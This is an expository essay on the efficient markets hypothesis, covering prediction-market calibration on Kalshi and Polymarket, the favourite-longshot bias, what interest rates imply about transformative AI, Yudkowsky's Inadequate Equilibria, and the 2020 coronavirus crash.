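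Surveys of professionals predict exchange rates two years ahead better than a no-change forecast does. Kremens and colleagues studied forecasts that banks and investors made for six currencies against the dollar between December 2009 and March 2019. The gap in interest rates alone explained 3.1 per cent of the variation in later exchange-rate movements, and adding the survey raised this to 16.9 per cent. Nine years of forecasts contain only about five separate two-year periods, but Kremens and colleagues found similar results in data going back to 1994. The same forecasters did poorly over periods of less than a year, for which a no-change forecast is still the safer choice. Their success owed little to private insight, because three publicly known economic measures explained more than half of the variation in their forecasts and the rest did not help predict exchange rates.

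Oil futures have a mixed record as forecasts. If oil costs 80 dollars a barrel today and 74 dollars for delivery in a year, traders may expect the price to fall, or producers may be accepting less than they expect the oil to fetch in order to avoid the price risk. Ron Alquist and Lutz Kilian found in 2010 that futures prices tended to be less accurate than a forecast of no change. Reinhard Ellwanger and Stephen Snudden reached a more favourable conclusion in 2023, in *Futures Prices are Useful Predictors of the Spot Price of Crude Oil*.

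Market prices have done better at predicting decisions by the US Federal Reserve, which usually signals its intentions. A no-change forecast would have missed all seven of the Fed's interest-rate increases in 2022. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, compared forecasts from interest-rate futures, a New York Fed survey of professionals, and prices on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange for contracts that pay 1 dollar if an event happens. About 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's typical error was very similar to the survey's. On the day before each meeting since 2022, the outcome that Kalshi traders considered most likely was the correct one, a significantly better record than that of the futures.

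Part of that advantage comes from the way the comparison works. Suppose traders see a 90 per cent chance that the Fed will leave rates alone and a 10 per cent chance that it will cut them by a quarter of a point. The futures price reflects the average, a cut of 0.025 points, which is certain to be at least slightly wrong, while a forecast of no change, the most likely outcome, will usually be exactly right. Two forecasters with the same beliefs would get different scores if one reported the average and the other the most likely outcome.

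Diercks and colleagues also found that Kalshi predicted the main inflation figure better than the consensus of economists collected by Bloomberg. For unemployment and for core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, the two were about equally accurate.

The two markets sometimes disagree. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that before the Fed's meeting in late July 2026, futures implied a two-thirds chance that rates would stay the same, while Kalshi's odds were up to 10 points higher. If the true chance was 77 per cent, someone who could pay 67 cents for a contract worth $1 if rates stayed the same would have made 15 per cent on average. Rates did stay the same, but both markets had favoured that outcome, so one meeting is very weak evidence about whose odds were better.

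### Favourites and longshots

Thaler's hundred-to-one horse from the Chicago Booth Review debate wins about one race in 400. A winning £1 bet pays £101, including the returned stake, so the average payout is about 25p. The track's 17 per cent cut explains only a little of this loss. If that cut were the only distortion in the odds, the horse would win one race in 122.

This is the *favourite-longshot bias*, in which bets on unlikely outcomes lose more, on average, than bets on likely ones. Thaler added that favourites are the better bet but not good enough to overcome the 17 per cent. The odds can therefore overstate a horse's chances by a factor of three or four without giving anyone an easy profit.

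Economists have attributed the bias to a taste for risk, a tendency to overestimate small probabilities, and differences in what bettors know. Over longer periods, interest also affects prices. If money earns 4 per cent elsewhere and a betting contract pays no interest, a dollar certain to arrive in a year is worth about 96 cents today, so a favourite priced at 96 cents could be certain to win.

### Calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket

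Prediction markets offer a much larger test. Their prices are *calibrated* if contracts at 60 cents pay out 60 per cent of the time, and likewise at every other price. Bürgi and colleagues checked 313,972 prices from 46,282 Kalshi contracts, covering 2021 to April 2025. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and the forecasts improved as the closing date approached. But buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60 per cent of their money after fees, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit.

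The errors in the probabilities behind these losses are small. A line fitted to the prices gives a true chance of about 8.6 per cent for a 10-cent contract and 91.3 per cent for a 90-cent one. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella could ignore the difference, but it matters to a bettor. A 5-cent contract that wins 3 per cent of the time loses 40 per cent of the stake on average. The person on the other side pays 95 cents, wins 97 per cent of the time and makes 2 per cent on average. The average of those two returns is −19 per cent, close to the −20 per cent that Bürgi and colleagues report for the average contract before fees. This average is negative even though every dollar one side loses goes to the other.

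Fees make longshots worse still. For each contract at price $P$, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an existing offer

$$\text{fee} = 0.07 \times P \times (1-P)$$

River Markets, a trading firm, points out that this fee is largest at 50 cents, at 1.75 cents, and falls to 0.63 cents at 10 or 90 cents. As a share of the contract's price, it is 6.3 per cent at 10 cents, 3.5 per cent at 50 cents and 0.7 per cent at 90 cents. Traders who post offers and wait for others to accept them paid no fee until April 2025 and now pay about a quarter of the full rate. These traders lost 10 per cent on the average contract, compared with 31 per cent for those who accepted their offers.

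A trader could correct the bias by betting against longshots, but the rewards are small. In the example above, the favourite's 2 per cent return falls to about 1.75 per cent after the fee. In the median contract, both sides together had staked only 8,982 dollars. If 95 per cent of that was on the favourite, the total profit on that side would be about 150 dollars. But Bürgi and colleagues found the bias even in the fifth of contracts with the most money at stake, where it was only somewhat weaker than in the fifth with the least. It seemed to be fading in the first months of 2025.

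Thin trading also makes a price harder to read as a forecast. On 7 May 2025, six days before an inflation report, Kalshi traders could bet on whether monthly inflation would exceed 0.3 per cent. Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72 cents, while the website displayed 28 per cent, the price of the last Yes trade. A single purchase at 32 cents would have raised the displayed figure by 4 points without any news about inflation. Prices of very unlikely events are even less precise. Kalshi's lowest price was 1 cent, so an event with a chance of one in 500 appeared at least five times as likely as it was.

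Thin trading also affects longshots on Polymarket, an exchange where people trade similar contracts with cryptocurrency. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found that the least likely tenth of contracts had a half-spread (half the gap between the buying and selling prices) of 6.5 to 9 per cent, roughly ten times as wide as for American shares. Dubach thinks a shortage of traders willing to post offers explains this better than a fondness for longshots does.

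Polymarket's longshots have also lost money overall, but the average depends heavily on how researchers count. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026. Among the 561 million purchases whose outcome was known, they calculated these returns, before fees:

| How the average is taken | Below 10 cents | 90 cents or more |
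|---|---|---|
| Every dollar counts equally | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Every contract counts equally | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every event counts equally | +4.1% | +0.4% |

An event such as an election can have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate. If one event has nine longshots that lose 20 per cent on average, and another has a single longshot that gains 30 per cent, the average contract loses 15 per cent but the average event gains 5 per cent. On Polymarket, longshots did worse in events with many contracts, and worse still in the events that attracted the most longshot money. The −19.3 per cent figure is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from −47 to +8 per cent, because a few big wins or losses can change it. The same prices were good forecasts. Weighted by the number of contracts bought, they were too high by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

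Le looked for errors across the middle of the price range, from 5 to 95 cents, in data covering 353 million trades on the two exchanges. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, fitted the equation

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} = a + b\,\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

where $\pi$ is the actual chance of a payout at price $P$. If $a$ is zero and $b$ is 1, the prices are calibrated. If $b$ is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, so favourites win more often than their prices imply. If $b$ is below 1, prices are too extreme. Setting $a$ to zero, Le's estimates for Kalshi give a 70-cent contract these chances of paying out:

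| Subject | Last hour | Two days to a week before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 76% | 83% | 81% |
| Sport | 72% | 71% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Finance | 69% | 71% | 73% |
| Weather | 64% | 73% | 76% |
| Entertainment | 67% | 71% | 69% |

Most of the prices within a week of the outcome are close to right, but political prices are a clear exception. Still, the evidence is too weak to read every 70-cent political contract as an 83 per cent chance. Le counted every trade, and thousands of trades on one candidate win or lose together. Bürgi and colleagues gave each contract's daily price equal weight and found less bias in politics than in most other subjects. Le found the same political pattern on Polymarket, but people there bet on many of the same elections. Le also estimates that about half of the variation in $b$ across subjects, periods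 and trade sizes is statistical noise.

Traders also seem to prefer betting that something will happen. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly end in No. The professionals who take the other side profit from these bets and use the money to cover their losses to better-informed traders. This may help explain why prices can be useful forecasts even when many traders make poor bets.

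### Share prices and company results

A share has no final payout that would show whether its price was right, but researchers can check whether expensive companies go on to earn more than cheap ones. In *The Less-Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2024), Cliff Asness argued that the market has become worse at pricing companies relative to one another. Part of his evidence is the *value spread*, the ratio of expensive shares' valuations to those of cheap shares. If expensive shares sell for ten times the net assets in the companies' accounts and cheap ones for twice, the spread is 5. Asness found that the spread had become wide by historical standards, and he doubts that differences in the companies' prospects can justify it.

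William Ezratty, Gerald Garvey and two colleagues at BlackRock replied in April 2026 with *The Impressive Markets Hypothesis*. According to Alpha Architect (2026), they used the valuations of more than 3,000 American companies each year from 2004 to 2024 to predict each company's operating cash flow a year later. They controlled for current profitability to isolate what prices added to the information already in the accounts. A valuation one standard deviation higher predicted a cash flow of nearly 14 per cent of assets instead of about 10 per cent. Prices predicted no worse when the value spread was wide. Over time, prices became better at predicting revenue and worse at predicting how much of it companies would keep as profit. Ezratty and colleagues link the improvement in predicting revenue to data on card payments and web traffic, which provide a lot of information about sales but little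 about costs.

The reply is good evidence that share prices still contain information about the near future, but much weaker evidence that expensive shares are worth their prices, because next year's cash flow is a small part of what investors pay for. In the earlier example of a £100 share with a £3 dividend growing by 2 per cent a year, the next dividend accounts for only £2.86 of the price. Investors could predict next year perfectly and still be far too hopeful about the following thirty years. But Asness's measure can't distinguish investors' errors from accurate forecasts either, since the gap in valuations should also widen if the best companies really have pulled further ahead.

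Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. Asness's firm, AQR, runs strategies that buy cheap shares, and its clients could expect high returns if error caused a wide gap. BlackRock sells index funds and active management, and the reply is good for both businesses. It describes prices as impressively accurate, but also describes a "major opportunity" for active managers to research companies' costs.

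### What interest rates implied about AI

A bolder use of market prices is to infer beliefs about something nobody is directly betting on. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that low interest rates showed investors did not expect *transformative AI* within the next 30 to 50 years. They meant AI that could either enormously accelerate economic growth or, if its goals conflicted with human ones, wipe out humanity.

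The argument begins with saving. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have little reason to save today, and would rather borrow and spend some of the money early. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so interest rates rise until the two sides match. A standard approximation for the *real* interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

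$$r \approx \rho + \delta + \gamma g$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $\delta$ the yearly risk of extinction, $g$ the growth of spending, and $\gamma$ a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1 per cent, no extinction risk, growth of 2 per cent and $\gamma$ equal to 1, the rate is 3 per cent. Growth of 30 per cent would raise it to 31 per cent. A 10 per cent yearly risk of extinction, with ordinary growth, would raise it to 13 per cent.

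Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were far below such levels. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the market was badly underestimating it. Their later academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), makes the same prediction using standard asset-pricing theory.

Low rates are better evidence against near-certainty than against a substantial chance, however. Suppose investors see a probability $\pi$ that AI will transform the economy in ten years and that growth will then run at 30 per cent for twenty years. By the end people would be nearly 200 times as rich, and a dollar from an old bond would hardly matter to them. If AI killed everyone instead, the dollar would be worth nothing. Either way, a bond that promises one payment in 30 years loses about a fraction $\pi$ of its value today, and its yearly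 yield rises by

$$\frac{-\ln(1-\pi)}{30}$$

With $\pi$ at 20 per cent, that is only 0.7 percentage points, and even at 50 per cent it is 2.3 points. Government borrowing or a change in savings habits could easily hide the smaller figure.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also questions the link between growth and saving, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of what people already own, extra money soon loses its value to them. If it brings new things to buy, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save more for them, and rates could fall. Extinction risk, the other half of the argument, may not change people's saving at all, because someone who sees a 20 per cent chance of disaster still has to pay for retirement in the other 80 per cent of cases.

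A few well-informed traders can't be relied on to correct the rates either. They could sell long-term bonds short, but they wouldn't profit until other investors changed their minds. If that happened only when growth took off, the profits would arrive as everybody was becoming rich, when the traders would need the money less. If humanity went extinct first, they would never collect.

Later studies differ on the direction of the effect. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect their wealth when transformative AI is invented to determine how much AI labour they will control. In the model, they compete to own capital beforehand, even at a lower productive return, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16 per cent, from about 3 per cent without the competition. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi reported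 in 2025 that long-term American bond yields tended to fall after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. The releases may have made investors less hopeful about growth, or they may have made extreme outcomes, good or bad, seem less likely.

Real rates have risen since the original argument. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from roughly 1.5 per cent in January 2023 to roughly 2.5 per cent during 2025. If AI explained the whole increase, the formula above would imply that the probability of transformation or extinction had risen by about 26 percentage points. Larger government deficits and central bank bond sales could also explain the higher yield, and the yield alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

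## Using market efficiency as a default

A forecaster who disagrees with a market price has to judge whether the price or the forecast is more likely to be wrong. Market efficiency offers a starting presumption that other people have probably already had the same idea and that the forecast probably won't beat the price. Evidence can overturn this presumption, but it often takes more evidence than people expect.

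### Testing an idea of your own

Suppose 2 per cent of promising trading ideas are real, meaning that they would make money after costs. A forecaster checks an idea against past prices, with a test that passes 80 per cent of real ideas and 5 per cent of false ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 16 of the 20 real ones pass, but so do 49 of the 980 false ones. As with published patterns, false discoveries outnumber real ones, and an idea that passes is real only about 25 per cent of the time. If a fraction $p$ of ideas is real to begin with, the chance that one which passes is real is

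$$\frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

| Ideas that are real to begin with | Chance that an idea which passes is real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 7% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 46% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 94% |

Nobody has measured the values in the left-hand column, so the forecaster has to guess them from how many capable people have already looked for similar ideas. For a simple idea about a large company's shares, 2 per cent may be too high, because thousands of professionals search for such ideas and most of them trail the market. In a new market that few people study, 10 or 20 per cent might be reasonable.

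A pass multiplies the odds that an idea is real by 16 (80 divided by 5). If the idea passes again on fresh data, the chance that it is real rises from 25 to 84 per cent. Testing it again on the same years adds almost no evidence, because a false idea that passed by luck in those years will pass again. If the forecaster tried ten unrelated versions before one passed, a false idea had about a 40 per cent chance of passing, and the chance that the idea is real after its first pass falls from 25 per cent to 4 or 5.

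Whether a 25 per cent chance is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a real idea would earn £300 more than an index fund on £10,000, and a false one would lose £100 in dealing costs. At 25 per cent the forecaster just breaks even. A false idea should lose only the dealing costs, because shares bought for a bad reason should still earn the normal return on average. If amateurs could reliably pick losers, professionals would profit by betting against them. But someone who puts all their savings into one share also takes on a great deal of risk for no extra return.

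### Efficient for whom

The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) that efficiency is relative to the observer. A price is efficient for you if you can't predict which way it is wrong, even if someone else can.

Suppose the shares in 100 takeover bids like the earlier one are all priced as if the chance of approval were 80 per cent, but the old competition rulings point to 85 per cent for half the bids and 75 per cent for the other half. A lawyer who has read the rulings knows which shares are about £1 too cheap and which are about £1 too dear. Someone who has read only the newspaper knows that most of the prices could be improved, but has no better guess than the current price for any one of them.

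Yudkowsky compares this with asking a vastly more capable AI how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun. Its answer won't be exact, but a person who thinks it must be 10 per cent too low because hydrogen atoms are so light should realise that the AI has allowed for their lightness. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* uses share prices as the model for this relationship between people and a more advanced agent.

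Real markets fall far short of that standard. Such an AI could presumably find many profitable errors in today's share prices, and a few human traders can too. If even the AI couldn't beat market prices, people could settle hard scientific questions by opening a market on the answers. To defer to a price, a forecaster only needs to doubt that they know something the traders have missed.

### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

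Yudkowsky also separates three properties that people often confuse. In an *efficient* market, you can't predict how prices will change, beyond the normal return. In an *inexploitable* one, you may be able to predict a change but can't profit from it. A system is *adequate* for some purpose if the people in it have already taken the obvious opportunities to achieve that purpose.

Shares in large companies are roughly efficient for most people, but houses may be only inexploitable. Suppose a town has 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 enthusiasts who believe that prices can only go up, and 10,000 well-informed investors who expect them to fall. The enthusiasts bid against one another until half of them give up. The investors can refuse to buy, but they can't sell a house short. They could bet against the shares of building firms, but that wouldn't put more houses up for sale. Houses that are obviously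 underpriced are much rarer, since any of the investors can buy one. A family looking for a home there should therefore check the price against local rents and incomes, even though no hedge fund could profit from the same calculation.

Fees and limits can have the same effect. At one point in the 2016 American presidential campaign, traders on the betting exchange Betfair put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 80 per cent, while the price on PredictIt, a small American site, was 60 cents on the dollar. Without restrictions, someone could have bought Clinton on PredictIt for 60 cents and Trump on Betfair for 20, and turned 80 cents into a dollar whoever won. But PredictIt took 10 per cent of profits and 5 per cent of withdrawals, and capped stakes at 850 dollars per contract. After fees and taxes, Yudkowsky expected to gain little more than 30 dollars from betting on Clinton, so he didn't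 bet. The no-easy-profit claim held, although the two prices couldn't both have been good forecasts.

Medical research is his main example of inadequacy. His wife had winter depression, and the standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, did not help. He searched for studies of much stronger light, found none, and hung about 130 bulbs around their flat. Her depression mostly lifted. One patient with no comparison group is very weak evidence for a treatment, but he needed only enough evidence to justify buying the bulbs. Hardly anyone was competing to find unusual treatments for his wife, but many people compete for money, so he did not expect to get rich from the idea.

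His explanation is that a research project needs both a scientist and a funder. Suppose scientists look for projects that other scientists will cite, and funders look for projects that bring prestige. Then neither will pursue a cheap treatment that would save many lives but bring no citations or prestige. One unselfish scientist or funder can't fix this alone.

Yudkowsky thinks something similar happened with intravenous food for babies who can't digest milk. The only version that American regulators had approved contained fats that could destroy the babies' livers, although doctors knew of a better one. Some people did care about the problem. *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, describes parents who drove for hours every month to buy the better version from a hospital in Boston.

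### Carrying the idea beyond finance

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2017), in *Book Review*, shows how easily market-efficiency reasoning can lead to false conclusions. By that reasoning, American health care can't be overpriced, because an entrepreneur would already have gotten rich by opening cheaper hospitals. The argument fails because patients, insurers and regulators make it hard for a better hospital to profit. Yudkowsky warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing experts too easily, since anyone who relaxes their self-doubt even slightly can find some bad incentive in any institution and use it to reject whatever the experts there believe.

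Alexander mainly complains that the book is too hard on modesty. Yudkowsky says he would take modest people more seriously if he saw them achieving more than others. But much of the benefit of modesty comes from avoiding mistakes. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced he should buy a timeshare. His family would remind him that everybody who bought one regretted it, and he didn't buy. Alexander also objects that advice to trust your own judgement is safe only for people with good judgement, and compares such advice to an investment guide marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett.

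The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, doubts that bad incentives explain most failures. In about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies, he found a single person who could have solved the problem without losing anything and chose not to. If that is typical, an outsider can't always predict from incentives alone where an institution will fail.

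Scott Sumner extends the idea more cautiously in an article for Econlib (2022). He argues that markets for ordinary goods are becoming more like financial markets as shoppers get better information, and that they are often efficient enough to save people a long search. This seems right for buying a kettle, where a mistake costs little and thousands of customers have left reviews.

The presumption that experts are right is weaker outside markets, where people who spot an expert error usually can't profit from correcting it, so the error can last. But the presumption is also more valuable there, because outsiders who are wrong don't lose money and may never find out.

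### When to defer to a price

Five conditions make the presumption strong. The first is a large number of informed traders, because one of them probably already knows whatever fact the forecaster has just discovered. Their number helps less if they all read the same reports and use the same models.

Low trading costs matter because nobody will correct a pricing error smaller than the cost of trading on it. Short selling lets pessimists trade on what they know, so the price doesn't reflect only optimists' views.

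Traders have more reason to correct a pricing error when it will be resolved quickly. If they have to wait years, they earn little in any one year, and the price may get worse first. Repeated feedback also shows who forecasts well, and over time money moves to those people from others who only sound convincing.

| Condition | Large-company share | Thin prediction market | Expert consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
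| Informed participants | Thousands | Often only a few | Many, but with similar training |
| Cost of acting | Around 2p per £100 | Fees and wide price gaps | Dissent may harm a career |
| Betting against | Usually cheap | Easy, by buying No | Usually impossible |
| Resolution | Months for profits, never for value | Days to months | Days for weather, decades for some policies |
| Feedback | Frequent | Frequent for some subjects | Varies enormously |

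A saver should therefore presume very strongly that they can't beat the market's pricing of a large company's shares. They should be much less confident that the price equals the company's value, because there will never be a date when anyone can check. Prices in a thinly traded prediction market deserve less deference, and someone who has studied the question carefully may well have a better estimate, though they could earn little by trading on it. Those prices have still been useful forecasts on average, so a casual opinion is not a good enough reason to reject them.

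Expert consensus varies widely in reliability. Weather forecasters learn every day whether they were right, while central bankers may wait years for results and then disagree about what caused them. Yudkowsky criticised the Bank of Japan for keeping money too tight, and says Japanese asset prices jumped when the Bank announced a change of policy. Investors had apparently thought the old policy was bad too, so someone could disagree with the Bank and still agree with the market.

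American judges use a similar list, the Cammer factors, to decide in securities lawsuits whether a market was efficient. *Crypto Litigation and Market Efficiency* (Bishop, Levy et al., 2026) proposes a new set for cryptocurrencies, based on how prices react to news. A fast reaction is a reasonable legal test of whether a false statement moved the price, but it doesn't show that the price was right, because overpriced shares can react just as fast.

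A forecaster who wants to combine a price with their own view can weight each by its accuracy. If the market's typical error is $\sigma_m$, the forecaster's is $\sigma_f$ and the two errors are unrelated, the best weight on the forecaster's own view is

$$w = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

Suppose the price implies a 30 per cent chance and the forecaster's estimate is 60 per cent. If the market's typical error is 5 percentage points and the forecaster's is 15, the forecaster's view gets a weight of one-tenth, and the combined estimate is 33 per cent. If the market is thin and its typical error is also 15 points, the combined estimate is 45 per cent. But a forecaster who reads the same articles as the traders will tend to make the same mistakes. If the market's typical error is 5 points and the two errors have a correlation of one-third, the best weight on the forecaster's view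 is zero.

### The coronavirus crash of 2020

In February 2020, some amateurs who relied on public information disagreed with the stock market about the new coronavirus, and they turned out to be right. On 2 February, the *New York Times* reported that many leading experts thought a pandemic was now likely. On 5 February, Sumner wrote that share prices seemed inconsistent with the experts' view. He had no strong opinion and kept his shares. American share prices then reached a record high.

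Around 10 February, Wei Dai, a regular on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, bet on a crash by buying put options that would pay out if the S&P 500 fell roughly a tenth, to below 3,000, by 17 April. On 17 February, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to an obvious looming pandemic. Most who answered trusted the market over their own judgement, but one blogger, who hadn't made an active trade in ten years, sold a tenth of his shares.

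Prices began to fall on 20 February, as the virus spread in Italy. By 28 February the index was about 12 per cent below its peak, and on 23 March it reached its lowest point, 34 per cent down. Dai reported the results in *Open & Welcome Thread—February 2020* (2020) as they came in. The table converts these results, including those of a later bet on an even deeper fall, into the value of each 1,000 dollars invested.

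| | First option | Option on a deeper fall |
|---|---|---|
| While shares were still rising | $600 | |
| First reported gain | $2,250 | |
| End of February | $8,000 | |
| During March | $16,000 | $24,000 |
| Highest value reported | $27,000 | $53,000 |
| Next report | $24,000 | $43,000 |

Dai did not sell enough near the bottom. The US government and the Federal Reserve responded faster and on a larger scale than Dai had expected, and shares recovered. Dai had moved much of the money into options with later expiry dates, which became almost worthless. Dai lost about 80 per cent of the paper profits and ended with about ten times the original stake.

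Others did worse by staying out of the market. A commenter on LessWrong described an acquaintance who sold all their shares in February 2020 and still hadn't reinvested more than a year later. A fund that owned the whole American market returned 21 per cent in 2020 and another 9.5 per cent in the first months of 2021, so this person would have done better by keeping their shares, even though they predicted the crash correctly.

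### What the crash says about efficiency

Dai called the trade the "final nail in the coffin" of the hypothesis. After the first option had risen eightfold, Dai reasoned that traders on 10 February must have put the chance of things getting so bad at less than one in eight. Other critics add that the winners used only public information, which prices should already reflect according to the semi-strong form of the hypothesis.

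The finance writer Richard Meadows disagreed. He pointed out that the market started to fall in the last week of February, before most people had changed their plans. On 20 February Italy had only a handful of known cases, and health authorities had contained earlier threats such as SARS. Traders may have been right to wait for more information. He also argued that one good trade shows little, since somebody is always predicting a crash. He would want to see great wealth or a complete record of a person's investments before believing that they could beat the market.

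Sumner took a position between the two, writing for Econlib in April 2020 that the episode should make people believe in the hypothesis less, "but only a little bit". To him, calling it wrong would mean it was no longer useful, and he couldn't see how to use the market's error in future, since markets might overreact to the next virus. A few well-informed people will sometimes predict events better than the market, but others will wrongly believe that they can, and he knew of no way to tell them apart beforehand.

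The base-rate calculation shows how strong the evidence from one such success is. Suppose Dai had real insight and therefore put the chance of the February fall at 50 per cent, while the true chance for someone without insight was one in eight. The fall is then four times as likely if the insight was real, which raises the chance of real insight from 2 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. That is a substantial increase, but it isn't enough to reject the efficient markets hypothesis.

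For everybody else, selective reporting weakens the evidence further. If 40 people each make a different one-in-eight bet, about five will win by luck, and other people will hear about those five. A reader of Sumner's article said that at least one person who predicted this pandemic had also predicted the previous three, which never became serious. Dai accepted the point and said that outsiders should discount the evidence more, since they, unlike Dai, did not know about all of Dai's bets. Dai also listed several pieces of luck: options had been unusually cheap, Russia and Saudi Arabia had fallen out over oil production, and American health agencies had bungled testing.

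LessWrong as a whole has a weaker claim than Dai. *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early* compares the forum's posts with public events. The forum's most prominent warning to prepare appeared on 28 February, three days after the US Centers for Disease Control told Americans to expect serious disruption, and after the S&P 500 had fallen more than 7 per cent. The forum had a few earlier warnings, but a reader would have had to know which ones to believe.

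The best evidence that the market misjudged the pandemic is its record high in mid-February. If traders had seen even a 40 per cent chance of a pandemic that would cut share prices by a quarter, prices should have been about 10 per cent lower straight away. Perhaps they were too confident that governments would contain the virus. But people who bought in February and held on had made money by the end of the year, so the February price may have been closer to long-run value than the March price. The no-easy-profit claim holds up fairly well in this case, since even the most celebrated winner lost most of the gain by selling too late. The right-price claim looks worse, because it is hard to argue that the February and March prices were both right.

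### Whether the rule is too discouraging

*The EMH is False*, a March 2021 LessWrong essay, argues that people who believe markets are efficient have talked themselves out of large profits. It describes two trades that took some effort but no professional training, and an investment theme that its author thinks should have been obvious.

One trade was a bet that Donald Trump would not be president on 1 February 2021. A contract on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a dollar if he was, and nearly three weeks after he lost the election it still cost 15 to 17 cents. Someone who bet against it at 15 cents put up 85 cents and made 17.6 per cent in about ten weeks. The price was still 5 or 6 cents in early January. The author knew someone who had made over 100,000 dollars from similar bets on Polymarket.

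The other trade used *perpetual futures*, contracts that track the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. When a contract costs more than the coin, its buyers pay its sellers a small amount every hour. Someone who buys the coin and sells the same amount of the contract cancels nearly all the price risk and collects the payments. In the essay's example, a $32,000 account was earning more than $5 an hour, or about 2.6 per cent a week.

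The author thinks that after the program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go in 2016, investors should have expected rapid progress in artificial intelligence and bought shares in the companies likely to benefit. Over the next five years, Nvidia's shares rose fifteenfold and AMD's thirtyfold, while the S&P 500 doubled.

The theme is the weakest evidence of the three because of hindsight. The eight companies on the essay's list rose more than ninefold on average, but 3.2-fold without Nvidia, AMD and Tesla. Commenters replied that hardly anyone used AMD's chips for AI and that computer games and cryptocurrency had driven much of the demand. AI later became Nvidia's main business, so that part of the prediction has held up. The two trades are better evidence because the author had recommended them to others before the results were known.

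Critics of the essay concentrated on risks and obstacles. FTX didn't accept Americans. One American who tried to bet on Polymarket lost part of his money to network fees and never placed the bet. Another commenter needed about 15 hours to understand how such trades worked. For 15 hours of work, a 17.6 per cent gain pays about 12 dollars an hour on a stake of 1,000 dollars, and about 117 on 10,000. The cost-adjusted claim can explain why people with small savings ignored the opportunity, but it less easily explains why people with 100,000 dollars did.

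The essay dismissed the risk that FTX itself would fail, putting it at less than 1 per cent over a short period. For a trade that earned 5 per cent a month, even a 1 per cent monthly chance of losing everything would have left an average gain of about 4 per cent. But over 20 months, the chance of at least one such loss is about 18 per cent. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, 20 months after the essay appeared, and froze the money customers still had there. Traders who had taken their profits out in 2021 were fine. The returns had been so high because money left on the exchange could be lost in this way.

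Both trades were in new markets where moving money was slow and many professionals couldn't or wouldn't take part, so the presumption of efficiency was weak. Anyone who dismissed the trades because "markets are efficient" was applying a rule for large-company shares where its conditions didn't hold. But the essay goes too far when it suggests that even for shares, a convincing argument from a friend is nearly enough to overturn the presumption. If friends can argue convincingly for 80 per cent of real ideas and 30 per cent of false ones, a convincing argument raises the chance that an idea is real from 2 per cent to only about 5.

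The presumption of market efficiency probably does the most harm when people apply it to ordinary precautions as well as trading. Aaronson (2020), in *On “armchair epidemiology”*, regretted that the fear of looking foolish had kept him from warning his friends properly about the virus. A warning does little harm if it proves wrong. If £50 of food and masks would save a household £2,000 of trouble in a pandemic, buying them makes sense when the chance of a pandemic is above 2.5 per cent. A household could reasonably have bought them in February 2020 and left its savings in an index fund.
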